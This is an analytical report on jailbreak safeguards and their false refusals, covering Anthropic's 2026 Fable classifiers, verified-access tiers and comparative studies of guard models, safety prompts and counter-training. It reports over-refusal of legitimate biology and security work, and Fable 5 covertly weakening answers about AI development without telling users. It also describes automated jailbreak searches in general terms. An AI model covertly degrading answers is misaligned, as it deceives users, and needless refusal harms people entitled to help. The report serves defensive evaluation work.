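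Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those. At a false refusal rate of 0.38%, the filter also blocks about 3,800 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so only 2.4% of its blocks are correct. At a rate of 0.05%, it blocks about 500 legitimate requests, and 16% of its blocks are correct. Both rates come from versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but Anthropic's figures count all refusals, so the false refusal rates may be lower.

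If b is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false refusal rate, then the share of correct blocks is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

When harmful requests are this rare (small b), the false refusal rate f affects the share of correct blocks far more than the catch rate c does. A filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would still be correct in only 2.6% of its blocks if f stayed at 0.38%. For half of its blocks to be correct, the original filter would need to lower f to about one in 10,500. But if 1% of all requests were harmful, the same filter, unchanged, would be correct in about 72% of its blocks.

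A filter can be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are legitimate. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it blocks 40 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops, which may be reasonable for keeping someone from making a nerve agent but unreasonable for protecting a crossword. However, a block is poor evidence against the sender. If every request came from a different account and the developer suspended every account that had a request blocked, it would suspend 40 innocent users for each guilty one.

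The average also doesn't show how unevenly false refusals may be spread across subjects. If 1% of the million requests are about biology and all 3,800 false refusals are among them, the filter wrongly refuses 38% of biology requests and none on other subjects.

### Lookalike questions and real traffic

Researchers measure false refusals either with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones or with samples of real traffic. XSTest and OR-Bench are well-known collections of lookalike prompts. XSTest consists of short handwritten questions, many with an alarming word in them, such as how to kill a process on a computer. OR-Bench is much larger and consists of harmful requests that language models rewrote into harmless ones on similar subjects. Because each lookalike prompt is meant to be harmless, testers only have to count the refusals.

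OR-Bench and XSTest can give opposite results. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary refusal training made one small Llama model refuse far more OR-Bench questions but slightly fewer XSTest ones. A developer who ran only XSTest would have concluded that the training had slightly reduced false refusals.

False refusal rates are far lower in real traffic than on benchmarks, mainly because few people ask harmless questions that look harmful. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's traffic resembles the prompts in OR-Bench, and the chatbot refuses 30% of those requests and no other legitimate ones. Its false refusal rate is 30% on the benchmark and 0.15% across its traffic. A toxicologist, who often asks such questions, would experience a rate closer to the benchmark's.

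Nobody has labelled the refused requests in a traffic sample, so someone has to read private conversations and guess what each user wanted. People who have learned that a chatbot refuses their questions may stop asking, which lowers the measured rate without any improvement in the filter. Measuring a low rate also takes a large sample. At 0.05%, 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three refusals.

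The block rate also depends on whether it is counted per request or per session, and a company could truthfully report either. If a filter has a 0.26% chance of blocking each request, independently of the others, about 5% of 20-request sessions will contain at least one block.

Comparing the same model under looser and stricter safeguards shows the safeguards' effect without the need to label requests. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable scores 55.8% on a test of programming tasks and Mythos 60.9%, even though a weaker model takes over many of the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. Some of the gap may be chance. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research.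 The two gaps come from different tests, so they don't show whether the safeguards lowered scores less in the newer version.

### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with broader filters than it would have liked, so that the model could come out sooner. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. They sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic designed them to do this with most requests about biology and chemistry.

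Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's shell. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This ability is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

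According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes the many people who never ask about these subjects, so it is a poor guide to a biologist's chances of getting an answer from Fable 5. The safeguards that caused the false refusals also strongly resisted misuse, the company reported. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques added.

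Security researchers complained almost immediately about Claude Fable 5's safeguards. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who wrote that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch exciting but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Three days after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that many users found the safeguards too broad.

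Whether these complaints describe false refusals depends on who decides what is legitimate. In July Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work it means to allow, including news, education and general descriptions of attacks. Blocking a blog post about security would probably be a mistake by that standard. But the company means to block penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and find the weak points. A penetration tester with a signed contract has a legitimate request, but Anthropic would count the block as correct, so its count of false positives will be lower than the number of legitimate requests it blocks.

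These complaints came before the repair of the Amazon jailbreak, which made the filter flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

### The revised biology classifier

On August 7, nearly two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic replaced the model's biology classifier. It conceded that it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In its view, the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

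The company rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should benefit most, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Part of the difficulty is that drug development sometimes starts with a dangerous substance. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic parts of a snake venom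 that makes blood pressure crash.

The 85% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic described it in two ways. In August, it said the drop was in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it said the drop was in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on elementary questions and 100 on professional research. An 85% drop across all of them would leave 150, but the same drop in only the elementary ones would leave 235. Anthropic also didn't give the rate before the change in its announcements, so readers can't work out how often the new classifier wrongly blocks a question.

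Anthropic published much less about how the change affected security. It says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no attack success rate before or after. The missing rates matter because Anthropic says it both loosened the boundary, so that the filter allows more, and made the classifier better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. A more accurate classifier can reduce false refusals without weakening security, but a looser boundary on its own would probably let more jailbreaks through. Running the same jailbreaks against the old and new classifiers would show which effect was larger.

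The September announcement reports that Anthropic, two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and found no critical jailbreak. It does not include a comparable result for the biology safeguards.

With Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per session also fell by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code that exploits them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked, so some of the false refusals from the June repair may have ended because Anthropic decided to allow the behaviour.

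### What a blocked user gets instead

A user who is refused gets no answer, but knows it and can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. A user who gets a fallback answer loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If fallback answers are worth 80% as much on average, users lose as much from 3,800 fallbacks as from 760 refusals. The loss depends heavily on the task. Opus 5 can probably explain a cholesterol result about as well as Fable 5.1, but on the test of scientific research it scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. In a test of operating a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened, so each intervention counted the same as a refusal.

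A vaguer answer, such as a safe completion, can be better than either if it contains the part the user needed. But the user may not realise that anything is missing. If the crossword chatbot gives a deliberately weak hint, a reader may spend an hour on it before suspecting that the hint was weakened.

Fable 5 initially treated people working on advanced AI in a similar way. Goldman reports that a paragraph in its 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests, disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling", and other researchers accused the company of secret sabotage. Anthropic apologised within about a day and switched to visible fallbacks.

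Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, shows why a developer might be tempted to hide a safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and very few false positives. Telling people about blocks may therefore lead to more of them, and the company warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. But users who know that the model's answers on a subject may be secretly weakened have reason to doubt even the correct ones. Visible fallbacks also let users report mistakes, and the developer needs those reports to fix them.

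Filters affect even people they never block, because every user shares the cost of the extra computing. Anthropic's later classifiers need far less computing than its 2025 ones, though. Output filters that check an answer as the model writes it need not add a long wait.

The loss of privacy may matter more to businesses. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days, including traffic from companies that had arranged for it to keep nothing. It uses the records to find jailbreaks spread across many requests and to identify false positives. It concedes that the policy hurts its relations with customers. It has since let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without having their traffic kept while it builds a system that stores the records on their own infrastructure.

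### Verified access

A filter often can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal, because both may send the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Asking the user doesn't settle it, since a criminal can claim to have permission. Anthropic's safety assessment of Mythos 5.1 found that the model accepted such unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A verified-access programme checks the person or organisation outside the chat and then loosens the filter for that account.

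Base rates are the reason to block fewer requests from verified professionals. Suppose one in 20 requests from the general public to develop an exploit comes from a criminal. Blocking 2,000 of them stops 100 criminals and turns away 1,900 other people. If verification lowers the share to one in 2,000, blocking the same number stops one criminal and turns away 1,999 professionals.

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its strongest cybersecurity model to secure important software. A separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security teams. On October 6, the company merged the two into one programme with three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

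| Access | Who can get it | What it adds | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | A few days |
| Red Team | Organisations only, such as security testing firms | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Up to a few weeks |
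| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems such as power grids | Not stated |

Anthropic tested the effect of its access tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 by running ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, they blocked 46 at some point and the model completed the other four. With Red Team access, they blocked none. The model completed 34 and itself failed the other 16. The test doesn't give a false refusal rate for defenders, because the Defense tier isn't meant to cover most of the simulated attacks.

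A similar programme for the life sciences gives approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. By September it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

The Glasswing partners' results suggest how much legitimate security work a blanket block could prevent. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The total comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks the real impact is at least five times larger. Nobody has shown how many of these vulnerabilities the partners would have found with weaker models or other tools.

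### Objections to verified access

Verification favours people who already have an employer or a reputation. Independent researchers can't get Red Team access, however skilled they are. They can apply for Defense access if they have reported vulnerabilities before, but this is little help to a student looking for their first. Professionals outside the United States may have to wait for the government to approve wider access, even if their work is no riskier than an American's.

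The programmes also give a private company, sometimes together with one government, the power to decide who may use the most capable models. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the limits on AI development because Anthropic would still use its best model for research it restricted for others. He expected this to increase the imbalance of power. Verified access raises a similar worry, because the developer could be judging applications from its own competitors. Published criteria and an independent appeal would help but would also lengthen the wait.

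Verified accounts also create a security risk. They are worth stealing because a thief needs no jailbreak for the work their tier allows, and an approved employee could misuse one. Anthropic keeps some blocks in place for this or similar reasons. Even Red Team users can't deploy ransomware, for example. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse, with a temporary exception for some organisations that already had a no-retention agreement. A security firm may be unable to accept those terms if its clients forbid it to share their data.

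Even a fair and secure verification programme would help only people who know in advance that they need it. Someone trying to understand a worrying lab result won't apply and wait several days for an answer, so the ordinary filter's false refusal rate matters most for them.

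## How the three repairs compare side by side and in combination

The success rates reported for filters, counter-training and rewritten refusals aren't directly comparable, because the papers that introduced them used different models, attacks and graders. A fair comparison tests several repairs on the same models, with the same prompts and grader. Several studies from 2026 do this, although they mostly compare filters with safety wording and leave out counter-training, which requires access to a model's weights.

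### Seven safeguards and two attacks

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training. One was a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checked both prompts and answers. Another was a refusal-priming system prompt, which encourages the model to refuse. The rest were a check for unusual tokens, a perplexity filter, two probes that read the model's activations at different depths, and a voting method. The voting method sends the model four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, checks whether most of the answers refuse or comply, and returns one from that majority.

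The researchers used 100 harmful requests and ran two automated searches for jailbreaks, each three times, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard. A fluent-text search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. A rewriting search, in which a language model read the target's replies and revised its prompts, tried 24 per request. Both searches adapted to the safeguard they faced. The table also shows results for a fixed string of near-gibberish, and the share of 100 harmless prompts that got no answer.

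| Safeguard | Fluent-text search | Rewriting search | Fixed gibberish | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% | 39% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 26% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 8% |
| Unusual-token check | 74% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 29% | 26% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 32% | 15% |
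| Voting over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 5% | 20% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the fluent-text search. Its rate was 3% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.6%), compared with an interval of 69% to 79% for the undefended model. Voting helped a little, and the other five safeguards had no clear effect.

The rewriting search got past the guard model 19% of the time (interval 15.0% to 23.8%), even though it tried a thirtieth as many prompts. It succeeded only slightly more often with no safeguard, so the guard model added very little protection against this attack. The refusal-priming prompt, which had not helped against the fluent-text search, cut the rewriting search's success rate by about two thirds.

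A real attacker could try both searches. If an attempt counts as a success when either search works, the attack success rate is 76% for the undefended model, with or without the priming prompt, and 21% with the guard model. The guard model is therefore the best of the seven overall, but its 3% attack success rate makes it look much more protective than it is.

The study covers one set of requests, single messages and two attacks. An automated grader judged the answers. One of the researchers then labelled 618 of them by hand and found more of them harmful than the grader had. Using these labels for the fluent-text search would raise each safeguard's attack success rate by at most six percentage points, too little to affect the comparison between the guard model and the others.

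The second target was Llama-2-7B, also from 2023, which refuses much more readily. The fluent-text search succeeded 15% of the time with no safeguard, 5% with the priming prompt and 1% with the guard model. But even with no safeguard, Llama-2 refused half of the harmless prompts.

### When a second layer helps

Developers often combine repairs in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Suppose the filter on the crossword chatbot misses a share p₁ of jailbreaks, and the counter-trained model behind it would answer a share p₂. The solutions leak only if both fail on the same message. The probability of this is

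p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. It is zero if the filter's misses are no more likely than other jailbreaks to fool the model, and positive if the same jailbreaks tend to beat both.

With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, independent failures give 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If ρ = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × √0.0336, about 9 percentage points, for a total of about 15%. At these rates ρ can't exceed about 0.76, where every jailbreak that passes the filter also works on the model. The total is then 20%, and counter-training stops nothing that the filter misses. If no jailbreak beats both defenses, ρ is about −0.33 and the total is 0%.

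A second layer reduces attack success whenever it stops an attack the first misses. Whether the reduction is large enough to justify adding the layer depends on ρ, the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is hard to measure because the attacker chooses the prompts.

### What the study found about shared failures

Alotaibi and Ahmed first checked whether the same harmful requests got past different safeguards when the fluent-text search attacked each one separately. For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was clearly above 0.62, the average correlation between two runs of the search against the undefended model, so these results aren't clear evidence of shared weaknesses.

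Most of the correlation seems to come from the requests, because some are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard and others are hard. Controlling for this reduced the average correlation for the 15 pairs of safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards are not independent, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that any particular pair has a weakness in common.

The formula requires both safeguards to be tested on the same prompts, so the researchers also ran all seven safeguards on one set of 800 attack prompts. The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their failures were perfectly correlated. The guard model blocked 786. A developer should therefore check that each layer stops some attacks before considering how its failures correlate with another layer's.

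### The assembled stack

The fluent-text search succeeded about 2% of the time against all seven safeguards together and 3% of the time against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57% of attacks, while the best of them let through 65% on its own. None of the four pairs tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

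Alotaibi and Ahmed had also used the separate tests to predict how often jailbreaks would succeed against each combination, by counting the requests that got past every safeguard in it. They predicted 47% for all six safeguards together, ten points below the measured rate, and their predictions for all four pairs were also too low. They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards.

However, luck in the searches could explain much of this shortfall. A request that fails in one run may succeed in the next, so fewer requests succeed in every run than in a typical run. For two runs against the undefended model, with p₁ = p₂ = 0.74 and ρ = 0.62, the formula predicts that 67% of requests succeed in both. The predictions for three of the pairs were 65% to 67%, so repeating the search with no safeguard would produce nearly the same shortfall.

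The result on false refusals is stronger evidence of interaction, because it involves no search. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the voting method changes the text it reads, and together they apparently led it to refuse prompts it would have answered with either one alone. The full stack gave about one percentage point more protection than the guard model but more than tripled false refusals, from 26% to 83%.

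Even two parts of the same prompt can interact. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that adding example exchanges to a system prompt can strengthen one style of safety instruction and weaken another. Testing the examples and the instructions separately would not show this effect.

### Better combinations of filters

The 83% comes from a stack that the researchers assembled to study how safeguards fail, and a developer can choose layers more selectively. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences and many combinations of them. It measured how much each reduced the success of five kinds of attack on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, counting a request as a success if any of several attempts worked. It measured usefulness by how often another language model rated the defended model's answers above a reference model's,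 averaged over three newer models.

| Defence | Fall in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard model on prompts (86 million parameters) | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Larger guard model on prompts (7 billion) | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Both of these | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Two guard models on prompts, two on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two on prompts, a self-reminder, three on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% |

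The falls are relative, so an 80% fall would take a success rate from 50% to 10%. Guard models did far better than safety wording. Peng and colleagues had also found in *Rapid Response* that a trained guard model beat added wording once the guard had enough examples.

When used separately to filter prompts, the two guard models left 46.0% and 20.1% of successful attacks. If their failures were independent, together they would leave about 9%, but they left 13.3%. This suggests that the two guards miss some of the same prompts, though the check is rough because the figures are averages over different attacks. Adding the smaller guard still removed about a third of the attacks that the larger one had missed, with no further loss of usefulness.

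The order of the layers can matter too. Combining the self-reminder with examples of refusals reduced attack success by 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other. The more protective order also reduced usefulness more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%.

Luo and Han then tested three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small but recent commercial models, using a mostly new set of harmful requests. The largest combination reduced attack success by 100.0% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without a defence, neither model refused any of 250 harmless XSTest questions, but with this combination they refused 7.6% and 8.0%. The pair of prompt filters reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%, and each model refused only 1.2% of the harmless questions.

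Comparing the combinations by their effect on usefulness reverses this ranking. The pair of filters lowered usefulness by 6.3% and 10.1%, while the largest combination raised it by 1.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and lowered it by 0.5% on Gemini. A developer who looked at only one of the two measures could easily choose the wrong combination for its users.

The researchers picked the attacks that worked best on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. They also avoided the most capable commercial models, partly because the attacks rarely succeeded on them in pilot runs. The percentages therefore apply only to known attacks on weaker models.

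### How much of the refusing a filter does

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a text-only guard model in front of two models that accept images, and counted the guard's refusals separately from the models' own. When the attacks were disguised text, the guard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts. The models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard produced only 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the harmful request was inside an image, the guard blocked nothing.

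The guard's share rose to 99% when the researchers let it read the plain request behind the disguise, and attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. No real filter could do this, since a user who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. But Zhang and colleagues found that several published testing programs can give the guard the plain request without the tester noticing, because they store only one version of each prompt.

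Counting blocked prompts can also overstate a filter's value if the model would have refused them anyway. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the outcome was nearly the same as without the probe because most of those attacks would have failed anyway. Comparing harmful answers with and without the filter avoids this problem, as long as the filter reads only what a user would send.

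### AlcaTRAz on 33 models

*AlcaTRAz* tested 33 open-weight models, many more than the other comparisons, on 1,120 harmful requests, each presented plainly and in 22 kinds of jailbreak. Its method adds punctuation to the user's message before the model reads it, in places that an automated search found to disrupt jailbreaks. The idea is that a jailbreak depends on its exact form more than an ordinary question does.

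A language model graded every answer from 0 to 10. High scores are bad for harmful requests and good for harmless questions.

| Defence | Mean score on harmful requests | Harmful requests scoring 8–10 | Mean score on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| Random deletions from the prompt (RA-LLM) | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Safety-first system prompt (Goal Prioritization) | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
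| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

AlcaTRAz nearly halved the share of severe answers with little loss in performance on short factual questions. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, gave far more protection, but the models it guarded answered almost nothing. The safety-first system prompt made harmless answers much worse and slightly increased the share of severe ones.

The comparison with Llama Guard is doubtful. A mean of 1.10 on ordinary questions from the website Quora implies that the guard blocked nearly all of them, yet usefulness fell by only 4.1% when Luo and Han used a version of Llama Guard to check answers. The AlcaTRAz paper acknowledges that its result may depend on thresholds and implementation, and it doesn't analyse the blocked questions. If the version it tested blocked almost everything, the good safety score is also of little use to a developer.

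The study added the fall in score on harmful requests to the change in score on harmless ones. By this measure, AlcaTRAz was the best of the four defences in 73.4% of model-attack combinations. Using the averages in the table, AlcaTRAz scores 2.17 − 0.27 = 1.90 and Llama Guard scores 5.35 − 7.52 = −2.17. The measure weights safety and performance on harmless requests equally, but a developer guarding against nerve agents might reasonably give safety more weight.

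AlcaTRAz may also score well partly because its punctuation rule exploits the grader's biases, since the same language model guided the search for the rule and scored the final results. The attacks were fixed in advance, and an automated search that adjusts random strings remained effective, with a median score of 8. More than a quarter of all attacked requests still got a severe answer, so AlcaTRAz would need other safeguards as well.

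### Seven models, two with defences

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) attacked seven open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with 250 prompts each. By their main grader, attack success ranged from 17.2% on Llama-3-8B to 62.0% on Mistral-7B, and larger models were not clearly safer. The choice of model can evidently matter as much as many repairs, although nobody has properly checked this grader against human labels.

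They tested defences on only two of the models, with 20 prompts on each.

| Defence | Attack success on Mistral-7B | Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Keyword list | 35% | 25% |
| Self-reminder | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |

The self-reminder did best on both models, but it achieved an 18.1% reduction in Luo and Han's tests, and the refusal-priming prompt had uneven results. The attacks may explain much of the difference. Niloy and Rahaman sent each fixed prompt once, while Luo and Han gave each attack up to 80 attempts per request. Safety wording that often makes a model refuse a single attempt may not make it refuse 80 in a row.

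The keyword matching used to grade the defence tests is a bigger problem. It missed refusals with curly apostrophes, so it recorded at least 80 refusals as successful jailbreaks in the main tests, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. A self-reminder could therefore appear to work just by changing the wording of a refusal.

The test used 20 prompts, so the rise from 50% to 60% with paraphrasing is only two more successes. The three filters blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but the false refusal rate could still be up to about 26%. The researchers did not measure false refusals for the self-reminder, and they call all the defence results provisional.

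### Counter-training and filters

None of these studies compares a counter-trained model with a filter, so they can't show which gives more protection for the same number of false refusals. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) did compare classifiers used as filters with counter-trained models, but only on one subject. The models' extra training data contained 11%, 15% or 16% jailbreaks. A higher share made the models harder to jailbreak but also led them to refuse more harmless requests. The experiment predates the filters and models that companies now use.

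*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, compares the training and computing that defences require. Developers have to repeat counter-training for every model, while many other defences need extra computing for every message. A company that runs one model for many users might prefer to train it once, while one that changes models often might prefer a filter it can reuse.

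The results of counter-training depend heavily on the method. *ASGuard* (2025) tested repairs for the jailbreak that puts requests in the past tense. Ordinary fine-tuning cut attack success on Qwen2.5 to 0%, but the model then refused 98.5% of harmless requests in one test. ASGuard's own method, which rescales selected activations, left attack success at 8% without such severe side effects. Fail-Closed Alignment, which trains several refusal mechanisms, also kept most of its models useful.

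A comparison can be unfair even when one grader scores every method, because a repair can change the kind of answer the grader has to judge. *AnchorRep* (2026) used simple text rules first and a guard model for unclear cases. On a general test set, the rules alone identified about 74% of the jailbreaks that the system correctly detected. Because a newly defended model's harmful answers were subtler, the rules identified none of its 13 jailbreaks that people had confirmed, and a grader that relied on those rules would have given the model a perfect score.

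### The results in one table

The table includes some results from earlier experiments to cover all three repairs. Each row compares the same model before and after a repair, except that Kim and Kim compare two forms of refusal used in training. An empty cell means the study did not measure that rate, or measured usefulness instead of refusals. Differences between rows from different studies may come from the attacks, models or graders.

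| Repair | Study and model | Attack success | False refusals | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model, fluent-text search | Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B | 74% → 3% | 8% → 26% | Yes |
| Guard model, rewriting search | Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B | 22% → 19% | 8% → 26% | Yes |
| Two guard models on prompts | Luo and Han, GPT-5.4-mini | Fell by 90.4% | 0% → 1.2% | No |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Sharma and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 4.4% | Up 0.38 points (all refusals) | No |
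| Llama Guard | *AlcaTRAz*, 33 models | 49.8% → 6.0% (severe answers) | | No |
| Added punctuation | *AlcaTRAz*, 33 models | 49.8% → 26.9% (severe answers) | | No |
| Counter-training on past-tense requests (2% refusals) | Andriushchenko and Flammarion, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% → 24% | 3% → 6% | No |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | Coalson and Hong, mean of five models | 28.4% → 1.6% | 7.6% → 20.4% | In three of six attacks |
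| Refusal-priming prompt, fluent-text search | Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B | 74% → 75% | 8% → 39% | Yes |
| Refusal-priming prompt, rewriting search | Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B | 22% → 7% | 8% → 39% | Yes |
| Self-reminder | Niloy and Rahaman, Mistral-7B | 50% → 10% | | No |
| Refusals that give only reasons | Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | 21% → 20% | 61% → 29% | No |
| All seven safeguards, fluent-text search | Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B | 74% → 2% | 8% → 83% | Yes |
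| Guard models and a self-reminder | Luo and Han, GPT-5.4-mini | Fell by 100.0% | 0% → 7.6% | No |
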